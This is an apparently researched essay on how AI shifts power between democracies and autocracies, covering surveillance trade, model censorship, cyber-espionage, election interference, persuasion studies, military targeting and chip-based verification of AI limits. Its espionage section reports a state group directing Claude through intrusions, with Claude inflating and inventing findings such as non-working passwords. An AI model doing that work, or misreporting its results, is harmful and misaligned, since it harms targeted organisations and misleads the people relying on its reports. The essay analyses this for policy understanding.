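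In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), the same economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found 1,636 international deals for this technology between 2008 and 2021. China was the seller in 250 and the United States in 215. American companies sold mostly to established democracies. China's deals were split almost evenly between established democracies and a group of autocracies and weak democracies, defined by low scores on the Polity index. When unrest in a country in this group rose by one standard deviation, the country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI that year. Unrest had no such effect in established democracies, or on purchases from the United States.

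Among these autocracies and weak democracies, election quality also declined in countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. Only 1 of 21 heavy buyers became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 lighter buyers. If the purchases made no difference, heavy buyers would still have had at most one of those six cases about 11 percent of the time. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the technology caused the decline, since a ruler who has decided to tighten control may both buy cameras and rig elections. They found a similar, though less certain, pattern for purchases from the United States, so replacing Chinese suppliers with American ones might do little for people in these countries.

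Newer studies cover later spending and a wider range of governments. Eleven African governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, according to a March 2026 study described in Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026). *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares surveillance and predictive policing systems under different governments and treats authoritarianism as a set of practices that technology can support in any country. The Chinese study is still at least as good a test as either of these of whether the technology keeps rulers in power.

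### How well AI can find opponents

Recognising a known activist in a crowd is much easier than identifying future activists in a whole population. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) explain why in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million are real threats to the government, and a system correctly classifies 99 percent of the threats and 99 percent of everyone else. It will flag 99 of the 100, along with about 10,000 innocent people. The police can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for suspicion, but then they will miss more of the real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI can't remove this trade-off.

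A language model could make the trade-off much less severe, though, by quickly reading the files of everyone the first system flagged. If this second check were also 99 percent accurate and made unrelated mistakes, the list would shrink to about 98 real opponents and 100 innocent people. In practice the two checks would share some mistakes, because both would rely on the same records.

A ruler may not mind much if surveillance raises false alarms. It only has to identify enough organisers and donors to make the next protest feel traceable, according to African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression*. Autocracies "may end up looking less violent" as a result, Beraja told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists for *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024). A country may therefore have few protests because people have learned that protest is hopeless.

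China's pandemic controls show how a surveillance system can backfire. A health code on each person's phone turned green, yellow or red, and a red code could confine someone to their home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from travelling to a protest about a banking scandal. That November, people in several cities protested against the controls, and on 7 December the government dropped many of them. Surveillance hadn't prevented the protests, but the authorities detained some of the participants afterwards, and the Communist Party kept power.

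In Iran, cameras that detected women without headscarves didn't keep millions of people off the streets in January 2026. The government survived because its forces and foreign militias fired on the crowds, killing possibly more than 30,000 people, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. Iran's rulers evidently still needed enough people who were willing to shoot.

### What rulers can learn from people who are afraid

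In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari suggested that AI could turn dictatorships' concentration of information from a weakness into an advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argued the opposite. Officials whose careers depend on good figures falsify them, and a system trained on false figures will repeat the errors. Democracies have biased algorithms too, but people there can complain about them in public, while a ruler who silences complaints may never find out that his system is wrong.

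Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, later called these arguments "plausibility claims" and described a test of a similar idea by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a Chinese social media company's model for judging how politically sensitive a post was. The more censorship and repression there had been, the less accurate AI was at censoring, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Frightened people don't write what they think, so the model's training data contains few examples of what it is supposed to catch. Adding more Weibo posts to that data barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could write more freely, helped a good deal.

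An autocracy can therefore avoid part of the problem by learning from free speech in other countries. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang, 2023) concludes that autocracies have the advantage, because they collect good data from democracies while democracies take in data tainted by repression. But foreign data are an imperfect substitute, because Chinese speakers abroad have different conversations from those that people in China would have if they were free to. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that users in China also keep inventing puns and other coded language to get past the censors.

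The harm that bad information does to a ruler depends on what he needs to know. In 1958 Chinese officials reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, nearly twice the real figure, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. A government today could estimate the harvest from satellite images without asking officials. It has no comparable way to measure whether people would support it in a crisis, because they have good reason to hide what they think.

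### Innovation under political control

Surveillance can also make an autocracy's technology companies more productive. In a 2023 study, Beraja and colleagues followed facial-recognition companies that won their first police contract after a period of local unrest. Two years later, these companies had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. Many of the extra products were for commercial customers. The companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract was with another part of government. The economists think the police helped by providing money and a great deal of surveillance video for training AI.

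This is good evidence that repression doesn't always hold back innovation, but facial recognition is an unusually favourable case. The police have far more video of faces than any company could easily collect, but they have no similar advantage in the text and code that language models mainly learn from. The study counts software products without measuring their quality, and it can't show whether the contracts drew engineers away from other kinds of AI.

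Censorship burdens Chinese developers, who must keep their models from producing content that threatens state power or social stability. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the country involved. Chinese models refused more often when the country was China. They also refused requests for help organising people more often than requests for help criticising the government, even when the gathering would be peaceful and support the government.

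DeepSeek's model seldom refuses outright but often censors sensitive material by omitting or rewording it, according to *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) found some censorship in Western and Russian models too, mostly tailored to the developer's home audience.

None of this research shows that censorship makes a model worse at programming or physics, and a shortage of compute alone could account for most of the Chinese lag. Censorship also doesn't fully protect the government. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to trick. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* describes a more optimistic view, that chatbots could undermine dictatorships because they are so hard to censor.

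Open societies have a clearer advantage in attracting people and money. MacroPolo, an American research group, found that 47 percent of researchers with papers accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, but only 28 percent worked there, while 42 percent worked in the United States. Investors also have reason to fear a government that no court can restrain. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share listing, which would have been the world's largest, ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them.

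But the American lead in attracting researchers is shrinking. Among researchers with papers accepted in 2019, 59 percent had worked in the United States and 11 percent in China. A democracy can also choose to become less open. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the visa that technology companies use to hire foreign engineers.

### Whether democracies fight and borrow better

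Scholars debated whether democracy makes a state stronger long before modern AI. In *Democracies at War* (2002), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam studied wars between states since 1816. Democracies won 93 percent of the wars they started and 63 percent of those in which another state attacked them. Dictatorships won 60 and 34 percent, respectively. Reiter and Stam thought elected leaders chose their wars more carefully because they could lose the next election after a defeat. They also found that soldiers from democracies showed more initiative and had better leaders in battle.

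Michael Desch, another political scientist, disputed this in "Democracy and Victory", published the same year. He argued that many of these wars were not fair tests, because the democratic side was already far stronger or had autocratic allies. In the Second World War, for instance, the Soviet Union did most of the fighting against Germany. Desch thought that wealth, population and other sources of power mattered much more than the type of government. Alexander Downes found in 2009 that the democratic advantage mostly disappeared once he included wars that ended in a draw. The 93 percent figure is based on only about 15 wars, so a few different outcomes would change it a lot.

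"The Democratic Advantage" (2003), by Kenneth Schultz and Barry Weingast, argues that democracies also have a financial advantage in long rivalries. States in such rivalries need to borrow, and lenders charge less interest if they trust a state to repay. In eighteenth-century Britain, lenders had influence in Parliament, which could punish a government that defaulted. France had about three times as many people, but its kings had defaulted repeatedly and had to pay higher interest. Britain could therefore pay for larger wars than its size would suggest. Schultz and Weingast thought the United States had a similar advantage over the Soviet Union.

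This advantage is not universal either. Sebastián Saiegh found in 2005 that democracies in the developing world paid about the same interest as autocracies and were more likely to reschedule their debts. In 2025, the Chinese government could borrow for ten years at under 2 percent, less than half the American rate. The lower rate doesn't prove that lenders trusted Beijing more, because it was partly due to China's very low inflation and its limits on moving savings abroad.

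AI would probably weaken the advantages that Reiter and Stam describe. If machines do more of the fighting, a war will kill fewer of a democracy's soldiers, and its leaders will have less reason to be careful about starting one. The initiative of ordinary soldiers will matter less too. Autocracies might also lose one of their handicaps. Caitlin Talmadge showed in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that rulers who fear coups often divide their commanders and restrict training, which makes their armies worse at fighting. A ruler wouldn't need to do this to machines that can't plot against him, though he would still have to worry about the people who control them.

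AI is less likely to prevent bad decisions by an autocrat himself. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how a dictator can become trapped by his own repression. Repression makes him safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore picks advisers for loyalty instead of competence, which makes a disastrous choice more likely. An accurate AI forecast would help such a ruler only if his advisers dared to show it to him and he believed it.

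Democracies' financial advantage looks more durable. Data centres cost tens of billions of dollars before they earn anything, so a country where investors trust the courts can build more of them. Companies and private lenders provide most of the money for American data centres, so Schultz and Weingast's argument about government debt doesn't apply directly. But in both cases, investors need to believe that the government will respect their claims.

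### How a shift in power could spread to other countries

A shift in power among leading states can affect whether other countries stay democratic. In *Aftershocks* (2017), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky found that waves of regime change in the twentieth century followed abrupt shifts of this kind. New democracies appeared across Europe after the German, Austro-Hungarian and Russian empires collapsed in the First World War. In the 1930s the Depression weakened the leading democracies while Nazi Germany recovered quickly, and fascism spread. The victors of 1945 created both democracies and communist states. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many countries in Eastern Europe and Africa held competitive elections.

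Gunitsky describes three ways in which a rising power changes other countries' governments:

- **Coercion:** it imposes its own system by force, as the Soviet Union did in Poland after 1945.
- **Inducement:** it uses trade, aid and support for friendly politicians to change what others gain from each system.
- **Emulation:** others copy a system that seems to be succeeding, as Brazil's Getúlio Vargas borrowed from European fascism in 1937.

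The pattern is persuasive but rests on only four great shifts in a century. World wars and depressions can also bring down governments directly, so it's hard to separate their effects from those of the shift in power. Many of the new regimes did not last, and most of the democracies founded in Europe after 1918 had fallen by 1939. Gunitsky's explanation is that the pressures and hopes behind a wave soon fade.

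Gunitsky's theory concerns abrupt shifts in power, so its relevance to AI depends on how fast AI changes relative power. If AI adds a little to one side's growth each year, there is no particular reason to expect a wave of regime changes. But if one state gained a decisive advantage within a few years, the shift would be at least as abrupt as those he studied. The winner could offer chips and models to governments that adopted its system. Others might copy that system because they credited it with the victory, even if the real cause was a larger supply of chips. Beraja and colleagues suggest another route, in which an autocracy exports the tools of repression.

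An American victory in the AI competition would not necessarily produce a democratic wave, because the leading state will induce other countries to become democratic only if it wants them to be. In July 2025, the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development, which had paid for election monitoring and independent journalism abroad. A Chinese victory could endanger weak democracies even if China had no interest in making them autocracies, because a president who already wanted to escape elections could point to China's success and get surveillance equipment from it.

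## What AI has changed in attacks on democratic states and in their use of force

Hostile states could do serious damage to democracies before they had capable AI. In 2015, the US government's personnel office discovered that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had stolen the records of about 21.5 million people. That December, Russian hackers cut off electricity to roughly 230,000 Ukrainians for several hours. An attack that involves AI is therefore evidence of a change only to the extent that AI made it cheaper, larger or more likely to work.

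### Espionage with fewer hackers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The group got into a handful of the organisations, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

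People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from studying a network to breaking into it. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

AI saved the group labour but gave it few new ways to break in, because the group relied mostly on standard security tools that anyone can download. If people did only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same team could in principle attack five to ten times as many organisations. The labour saving was probably smaller than that, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check the results. The group also ran its campaign through the computers of an American company, Anthropic,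 which could see the activity and ban the accounts. Hackers who ran an open-weight model on their own machines would avoid that risk, although their model would be some months behind the leading ones.

Several outside security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, had doubts and complained that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces that other companies need to look for the same intruders. Anthropic also corrected its first announcement, which had overstated the speed of the attack. China denied any involvement. Outsiders can't check the figure of 80 to 90 percent, and Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence, so it benefits if people believe that attacks are changing quickly.

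Even if every figure is right, the 2025 campaign's results were modest by the standards of Chinese espionage. By the end of 2024 another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies with no known help from AI. The 2025 campaign is good evidence that attackers' costs are falling, but weaker evidence that they can reach targets they couldn't before.

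### Mythos Preview and the time it takes to repair software

The model that the Chinese group used needed a lot of supervision. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about seven months later, on 7 April 2026, needed much less. Earlier models could find software flaws but rarely turned them into working attacks, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous best model on flaws in the Firefox browser. The older model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

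Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Skilled people had been searching the same programs for a long time, so the model did more than save labour.

Anthropic also set aside $100 million of free use for the partners who got the model first, to be spent on defence. The head start was valuable only while attackers had nothing as good. Open-weight models usually lag by four to seven months in cyber skills, so one would have matched it between August and November 2026. Kimi K3 was still far weaker in July, so the advantage lasted at least into the summer.

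Fixing flaws is now the bottleneck. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed when Anthropic announced it. Even after a developer releases a fix, everyone who uses the program has to install it. If 10,000 hospitals and utilities run a program and 95 percent of them install the fix within a month, 500 are still exposed. The fix also gives attackers a hint about where to look for the flaw.

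The makers of browsers and operating systems have probably gained from these changes, because they can search their own code for flaws early and send fixes to users automatically. A water company with twenty-year-old control software may be worse off than before. The best-documented break-ins by frontier models in 2026 were accidents at OpenAI, including the Medicare breach in Australia. These accidents are poor evidence of what a hostile state would do, but they show that frontier models can get into real government systems.

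### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. Developers can't fix them as they would a faulty program, so users have to move to a different cryptographic method.

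Post-quantum cryptography, a set of methods designed to withstand future quantum computers, already exists as a replacement and relies on different mathematics. The two companies say the weaknesses don't affect the American standards for it.

The companies told the American government about their findings before they told the public. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch to the new standards. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies' findings had prompted the warning. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. It saw no immediate threat, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026).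 The companies said the same, and Johnson (2026) took their statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption was imminent, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*.

*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that both companies now plan to switch their own systems to new security by the middle of 2027 instead of several years from now, and that they are restricting access to the research. Outsiders can't judge how large the danger is as long as the companies keep the algorithms and methods secret. But AI seems to have contributed new mathematical knowledge, which no amount of cheap hacking labour would have produced.

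Defenders are ahead for now because the first people known to have found the weaknesses reported them, but this lead may be short. Two laboratories made such discoveries independently within months, so a third could too, and the companies warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". Large organisations take years to replace their encryption, and in 2022 the American government gave itself until 2035 to do so. If the weaknesses affect the encryption of messages, replacing it will not protect messages that a foreign intelligence service has already intercepted and stored.

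The US government learned of the weaknesses before its allies did. American intelligence services could in principle exploit them against any country that hasn't yet switched, and smaller democracies have to trust the United States to warn them instead.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the most prominent case of a court cancelling a vote over online manipulation. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put below 10 percent, won the first round on 24 November with about 23 percent. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence notes on the campaign, and on 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the second round.

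The court gave two main reasons for annulling the election, according to *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025): the hidden use of digital technology and AI to promote a candidate, and undeclared funding. Georgescu had reported spending nothing. The court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, later said that it had to examine such a sharp rise in popularity with no declared expenses (Romania Insider, *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections*).

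AI's part in this is less clear than the ruling suggests. The court described campaign videos without the required labels and the misuse of social media platforms' algorithms. According to the declassified notes, one supporter paid TikTok users $381,000. None of this required a language model or a faked video. The algorithms that choose what TikTok users see are a form of AI, but TikTok runs them and had them in place years before the election.

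Russia's part is also in dispute. Romanian intelligence suspected a state actor, and officials pointed to Russia. In February 2026, Republican staff on the US House Judiciary Committee challenged this in *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II*. They cited internal documents in which TikTok said it had "not found, nor been presented with, any evidence" of an alleged network of 25,000 accounts, according to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, replied that NATO, the EU and Britain had documented Russian interference well and that it wasn't limited to one platform, according to Dumitrescu's *US House of Representatives*.

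Neither side is neutral, since the congressional staff were campaigning against European rules for online platforms and the European Commission was investigating TikTok over this election. That investigation was still open in January 2026, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). Romanian journalists reported that money from a governing party had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu.

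Nobody has measured how many votes the campaign changed. The annulment certainly did damage, because it cancelled more than nine million votes. Romanians voted again in May 2025, with Georgescu barred from standing, and Dan beat another nationalist by about 54 to 46 percent. An attacker who wants to discredit democracy may not need to persuade many voters if a court will cancel the result, or if the losing side believes the court should have done so.

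### Cheaper propaganda, small audiences

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, recorded 540 foreign influence incidents in 2025 and attributed 29 percent to Russia and 6 percent to China (EEAS 2026). It couldn't attribute the rest, though they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. Ukraine was the target in 112 incidents, France in 107, Moldova in 94 and Germany in 71.

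Operators used AI in 147 of these incidents, up from 41 the year before. They used it to write and translate articles, clone voices and make videos. Translators, actors and editors could do all of this earlier, but it cost more, and a single operator couldn't publish in many languages at once. Analysts also suspect a Russian network called Portal Kombat of a newer tactic that depends entirely on AI, which is to flood the web with multilingual text so that chatbots will absorb and repeat its claims.

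In her foreword to the count, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, writes that the use of AI has grown "exponentially". But her service's analysts found that much of the AI material was of low quality and few real people engaged with it, and that ordinary viewers could easily recognise some of the videos as fake. They also warn that their incidents aren't a representative sample. For instance, 88 percent of the posts and videos they recorded were on X, partly because X's data is easier to collect than other platforms'.

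Moldova's pro-European governing party kept its majority in the parliamentary election of September 2025 despite a heavy Russian campaign. The campaign may still have had some effect on the vote.

### Persuasion in a trial and votes in an election

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the elections of 2024 and concluded that people had overestimated the effect of AI, which many commentators had expected to flood voters with convincing lies, and that politicians who were willing to lie mattered much more. They also gave reasons to expect small effects in future: voters' loyalties form over many years, people with so much else to watch are hard to reach, and mass persuasion seldom works well with any technology. They cited an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections.

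In experiments published in 2026, AI appeared far more persuasive than an advertisement. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for the same ten British policies in text chats with thousands of volunteers. They measured how far the volunteers' agreement shifted on a 100-point scale, compared with others who had chatted about something unrelated. Ordinary people shifted agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. AI shifted it by 12.9 points in the first experiment. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them made them only a little more persuasive.

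AI's advantage came mainly from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost at once and so made many more factual claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The volunteers also weren't very good at telling true claims from false ones, and false claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones. An attacker therefore loses little persuasive power by making false claims.

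But all these volunteers had agreed to a conversation, typically 14 minutes long, that was meant to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. In the study, 3,160 American voters were given a general-purpose chatbot. For some, it secretly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. After eight weeks, the subject had never come up for 40 percent of this group. Other participants used an unbiased version and then had one openly persuasive chat.

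| What people experienced | Change in their views | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A persuasive chat with AI, measured immediately | 12.9 points on a 100-point scale | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| The same kind of chat, measured 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points on a 100-point scale | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| One openly persuasive chat | 21 percentage points of support for a policy | Velez and colleagues |
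| Eight weeks with a secretly biased chatbot | 1 percentage point of support for a policy | Velez and colleagues |

The last figure is too small to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive measure in the same experiment picked up a slight effect. People with the biased chatbot were also more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it. This is the closest test so far of the worry that a government could order the developers of Chinese chatbots used in democracies to slant them quietly. Such an order would probably achieve little unless the developer made the bias much more obvious. A developer could do more by training the bias into the model, which Velez and colleagues didn't test.

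A small effect can still decide a close election. In the first round in Romania, fewer than 3,000 votes separated the second and third candidates, and only the top two advance. An attacker whose messages changed the vote of 1 percent of the people who saw them would have had to reach 300,000 voters to change 3,000 votes. With conversations that changed the vote of 21 percent, reaching about 14,300 would have been enough. But voters are harder to persuade about real candidates than about a basic income, which Velez and colleagues chose because few Americans have firm views on it. An attacker also can't know in advance where the margin will be that small, and rival campaigns can use the same technology.

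AI lets attackers produce content at little cost and use chatbots that can keep trying to persuade people indefinitely, but attackers still have trouble getting voters to listen. Simon and Altay's account of past elections holds up well. It would be less reliable if many people began asking chatbots how to vote, but that is still rare. In late September 2026, shortly before the American midterms, only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

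### Drones that can finish an attack alone

In Ukraine, AI has improved small drones, which both armies were already using in enormous numbers. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, estimated in February 2025 that these drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. People steered nearly all of them, mostly by radio. Between 60 and 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, often because the Russians jammed the signal.

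Kateryna Bondar reported in a March 2025 CSIS study that letting AI steer drones over the last stretch of flight raised the share that hit their targets from 10-20 percent to about 70-80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about seven drones for each hit without AI steering and one or two with it. Bondar relied largely on people in Ukraine's armed forces and drone industry, some of whom had reason to praise the technology, so the improvement may be smaller in ordinary use.

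Such drones were still rare at the time. Ukraine bought about 10,000 of them in 2024, when its factories made nearly two million drones of all kinds. In 2025 the company Auterion agreed to supply another 33,000 guidance kits under an American contract. Both armies also found that they could get round jamming without AI by controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked strategic bomber bases in Russia with 117 drones that had been smuggled into the country in lorries. Ukraine's security service said that the drones hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. The service also said that some drones used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their signal. The operation depended more on the smuggling, which had taken a year and a half, than on the software.

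AI guidance has probably helped Ukraine more than Russia so far, because Ukraine has fewer soldiers and is mostly trying to stop vehicles and infantry from crossing open ground. But Russian factories have been putting similar guidance into their drones, and each side has quickly copied the other's improvements throughout the war.

### Choosing targets faster

The American and Israeli armed forces have used AI mainly to decide what to strike. Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied an American army corps that used the Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images and other intelligence on one screen. She reported in 2024 that in exercises about 20 people could match the output of the targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said that Israel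 used to identify about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war.

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 used such tools on a larger scale. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded it, said in March that AI was doing in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that people still made the final decision on every strike. His statement included no figures for how many targets AI had found or how often it was wrong.

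Those missing figures matter because, at the same error rate, a faster system makes more mistakes. If one target in ten is wrong, an office that identifies 50 a year makes five mistakes a year, while a system that identifies 100 a day makes ten a day. A human check helps only if the reviewer has enough time. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target suggested by an AI system. The Israeli army disputed this account.

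Faster targeting has so far favoured strong attackers, since the United States and Israel used it against enemies with much weaker air defences. Nobody has yet tested it in a war between equals, in which each side would try to destroy the other's satellites, networks and headquarters.

### Fewer casualties, faster decisions and consent to war

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who had a say would hesitate to start a war, because they would have to fight it and pay for it. Military AI could weaken that hesitation, since the opposition would have fewer deaths to blame on the government. It could also leave the legislature out of the decision, because legislators can't debate how to respond to an attack that unfolds in minutes, and a government may claim the same urgency when it strikes first. A leader who wanted to launch a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme would then meet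 less resistance at home.

The political scientist Jonathan Caverley made the related argument in *Democratic Militarism* (2014) that when a democracy fights with expensive machines instead of many soldiers, and the rich pay most of the taxes, the average voter bears little of the cost of a war and has less reason to oppose it.

Remote weapons have already helped American presidents get around a legal limit on the use of force. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past that limit, arguing that the campaign did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced so little danger. In the autumn of 2025, the Trump administration made much the same argument about its strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs. Drones carried out most of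 those strikes, and the boats' crews couldn't hurt any Americans. On this reasoning, a president has less need for Congress's approval as he puts fewer soldiers at risk. Neither campaign depended on AI, but the argument would apply even more strongly to autonomous weapons.

Experiments on voters give moderate support to the worry that people accept war more readily when it puts fewer of their own side at risk. Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found in 2011 that Americans were less willing to support a hypothetical war if the government would draft people to fight it, so personal risk does make voters more careful. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that using drones instead of troops made some operations more acceptable, but the effect was uneven, and people still cared about what the operation was for. Christopher Gelpi,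 Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler studied American opinion during the Iraq war and found that people would tolerate casualties if they expected to win. Saving soldiers' lives might therefore do little for the popularity of a war that voters think is hopeless.

Rivalry can change opinion too. In a 2016 experiment, Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they heard that other countries were doing so.

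All these experiments used imaginary cases, and none involved a war in which AI had replaced most of the soldiers. They also measured people's support for using force, but not what happens afterwards. Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games in which military officers and other national security professionals responded to the loss of an aircraft. Participants retaliated less strongly when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a crew. Something similar happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would not have been proportionate. Using machines may therefore make confrontations easier to stop as well as to begin.

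How many lives the machines save depends on the enemy. Both sides have used drones heavily in Ukraine, yet CSIS estimated in January 2026 that Russia had suffered about 1.2 million casualties there and Ukraine 500,000 to 600,000. A democracy that fought an equally strong opponent would probably lose enough people for voters to notice. The restraint is more likely to weaken for small, repeated strikes on opponents who can't hit back, like the crews of those boats.

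## Whether rival states can limit AI and check compliance

The United States and China could avoid some of the dangers of racing by agreeing to limit AI. They would need a limit that both prefer to an unrestricted race, a way to detect breaches, and a response that takes effect before the country that cheated has won. By early December 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI but had set no limit on how powerful it can become.

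### What an agreement would need

Governments could cap the number of operations a developer may use to train a model, bar developers from letting AI systems build their successors without human supervision, or require a wait between generations of models. They could also promise to keep people in charge of certain weapons. That promise requires little sacrifice but is very hard to check, because a drone that needs a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. A cap on training would be a larger sacrifice but easier to check, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are difficult to hide.

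A cap that both the United States and China would accept is hard to find. If all training stopped today, China would stay about seven months behind. If the cap were a little above the best American models, China could catch up, which many Americans want to prevent.

The checks don't have to catch every breach. In the earlier worked example, mutual restraint was worth 60 to each state, racing alone 90 and racing together 5. Suppose one state cheats, and its rival has a probability d of finding out early enough to race as well. Cheating is worth 90 − 85d on average, which is less than 60 once d is above about 0.35. But if victory is worth 200 instead of 100, racing alone is worth 185 and racing together 40, and d has to be above 0.86 for restraint to be the better choice. A government that expects AI to bring a decisive advantage will therefore want much better checks than one that expects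 modest gains.

### Counting chips and watching what they do

Most proposals begin with chips, because a few factories make them and inspectors can count them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that governments track who owns each advanced chip and that inspectors examine a random sample for signs of forbidden training. If a state secretly used 1 percent of its declared chips for such a run, examining 300 chips would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one used for the run.

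Sampling doesn't help with chips that a state never declared. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier models, would take 30,000 hidden H100s about 14 weeks at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. At $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case would have held about 62,000 chips, roughly twice that number. Inspectors would also have to monitor the factories that make Huawei's chips, which would require the Chinese government's permission.

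Satellites can find large data centres, but they can't count chips accurately. The estimate for Huawei's Horinger site, for example, is uncertain by about 105,000 H100s, more than three times the size of the hidden run. Inspectors inside the building could count the racks, but they might also learn how to sabotage the site or steal its models, which is a reason for both governments to keep them out. A developer could also split a run between several smaller sites, though slower links between them would make training less efficient.

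Even a complete count wouldn't show what the chips were doing. Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is working on, and that developers keep a record of how they trained the model. Inspectors would repeat a small part of the training and compare the result with the snapshots. A state could defeat this by tampering with the chips' software or by using older chips that can't make the snapshots. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can also be hard to detect because the model spends much of this training producing answers, which from outside can look like ordinary service to customers.

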